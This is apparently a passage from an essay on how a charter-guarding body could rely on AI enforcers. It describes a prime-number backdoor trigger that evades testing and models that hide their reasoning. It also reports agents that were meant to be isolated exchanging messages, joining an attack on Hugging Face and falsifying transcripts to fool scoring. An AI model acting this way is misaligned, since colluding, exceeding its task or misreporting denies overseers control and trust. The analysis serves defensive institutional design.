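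AI models have become fairly good at legal work. When experimenters anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading international law moot court in 2025, the arguments earned average to superior scores, although the judges found the substantive analysis weak. But a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe how to identify a rule of customary international law but had not used that method to reach their own answers. Developers who penalise bad reasoning may teach a model to hide it. An agent's written reasons are therefore weak evidence that it followed the charter, and the guardian would have to test its behaviour in many staged cases.

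An agent might argue that the charter binds only states and the three bodies, not software. Naming the agents in the text would help prevent this. But the text can't protect against someone changing the agent, as its developer could through further training, hidden instructions or output filters. The member states could publish their agents' instructions, but each would still have to verify that the others' agents run on them and continue to do so.

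### Whoever writes the update

Suppose the enforcer has ten thousand machines that refuse unlawful orders, and a company sends them new software every month. The commander can no longer seize the launch site, because the machines would refuse, but the company could seize it with one update. In Hobbes's terms, the company commands the militia, even if it owns no weapons and the charter never mentions it. Decisive force now lies with whoever can train the machines, update them or access the computers they run on, and with any government that can compel those people.

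An automated enforcer with a secret loyalty could pass every test. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a system might behave badly only when it receives an input that testers cannot produce. For example, an engineer could multiply two enormous prime numbers and hide the product in the enforcer's software. The enforcer would obey the charter until somebody sent it the two primes. It could quickly check that they multiply to the hidden number, but nobody could work out the primes from that number alone, so no test would trigger the betrayal. Investigators might find the loyalty by examining the system's internal workings, though it is uncertain how well anyone will be able to interpret advanced AI.

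The guardian can divide the power to update much as it could divide the enforcer. Five states could each hold a key, and the machines would accept an update only if three had signed it. This would stop the company or any one state from acting alone. However, the keys don't help if the holders sign an update without finding the engineer's trick. Three key-holders are also fewer people to bribe or threaten than 300 soldiers, so each state should require a panel of people to agree before it uses its key.

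Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share models, training data and training code with auditors, who can look for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, and to prevent any one person from directing enough AI systems to carry out a coup. If each of the guardian's five forces used a different supplier, a dishonest engineer at one company could corrupt only one force. But only a few companies may be able to build good enough systems. If those companies train on each other's output, or use the same AI to write their code, their systems may also share faults.

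The number of updates matters too. Suppose each one independently has a one in ten thousand chance of carrying a secret loyalty that nobody finds. Monthly updates for a century give an 11% chance of at least one such loyalty, while yearly updates give 1%. But a well-equipped group could more easily outwit machines that get new software only once a year. Updating the five forces one at a time would help if a fault appeared quickly, though a patient engineer could wait to exploit it until all five had it. Stopping updates altogether would leave the original trainers' mistakes in place permanently.

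Even with the role divided, somebody still has to guard the data centres and the key-holders, so the regress that Hurwicz described continues. But the division restores people's ability to refuse. An engineer, auditor or key-holder who distrusts an update can decline to approve it, as a soldier could once decline to occupy the site. There would be far fewer of them than there were soldiers, so the charter should protect them from dismissal and let them explain a refusal in public.

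### Three bodies on copies of one model

If one company's AI is clearly the best, the monitor, the adjudicator and the enforcer may all want to use it. The table uses some earlier figures to compare independent bodies with copies of one AI that always make the same mistakes.

| What could happen | Independent systems | Copies that always err together |
|---|---|---|
| Three bodies in sequence block a real threat, if each does its job 95% of the time | 86% | 95% |
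| They block a harmless project, if the monitor and the adjudicator each condemn 5% of these and the enforcer carries out 95% of orders | 0.24% | About 5% |
| Two monitors both miss a real threat, if each misses 10% | 1% | 10% |
| At least three of five forces are corrupt, if each has a 10% chance | 0.86% | 10% |

Copies block more real threats in the first row because they never disagree. In every other respect, the guardian is a single body again, although its charter still lists three. A vote among copies would not fix this. If eleven copies each independently misread the charter 10% of the time, a majority misreads it only about 0.03% of the time. But if all eleven learned the same mistake in training, they will all vote for it. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes majority votes only against drift that is effectively random.

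Real AI agents probably fall somewhere between these two columns. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research examined what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on their message board at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined. If each had independently had a 10% chance of joining, about 53 would have done so.

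The agents read the same messages, so they did not decide independently. They were also far from a random sample. Those that found the board had usually been given an impossible task by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat, and the 700 were at most a few per cent of all the agents launched. The incident is therefore better evidence that misconduct spreads among agents in contact than that every copy will misbehave. Using different models may not be enough to prevent that spread, since the agents on the board ran on at least two models, both OpenAI's.

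According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and because they tended to help their peers. This is worrying for anyone relying on agents to refuse unlawful orders, since an enforcer's agent could likewise go through every step of the legal check, find a breach and carry on. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but the attack went ahead without it.

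A single agent organised much of the earlier work on cheating and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of thirty agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received tasks that traced back to it. One corrupted system in the monitor might similarly recruit the judges' assistants and the enforcer's machines. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, the investigators also found parts that agents had falsified. The falsifications were small, and agents that explained their interest in altering transcripts said they wanted to fool the automated scoring and did not mention deceiving people. Even so, the guardian's monitor should not depend on records that the machines can edit.

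OpenAI had not built these agents to guard a charter, and better training may make later ones more reliable. Checking that will require outsiders with more access than this investigation had. The three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, which shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove non-public information from their report. They say nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The guardian's monitor would need a right under the charter to such access to the other bodies' machines, because a supplier hiding a secret loyalty would not grant that access voluntarily.

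The three bodies should also share as little software as possible. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found one another through an internal service they all used. The monitor could send its reports on a fixed form containing only coordinates, dates and pictures, which would leave little room for one system to persuade another. But the form would also leave out some of an analyst's expertise.

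Adjudication is the best role to keep for people. The adjudicator hears few cases, and an interim hold can give it time that the enforcer doesn't have. Human judges can take bribes or join a faction, but they are less likely to repeat the monitor's mistakes than a copy of its software would be. If the judges and the monitor each wrongly condemn 5% of harmless projects, and their errors are independent, the guardian's rate of wrongful blocking returns to 0.24%. The judges would lose that independence if they relied on summaries written by a copy of the monitor's model. The permanent advocate should therefore use a different supplier's system and be able to show the judges the original pictures.
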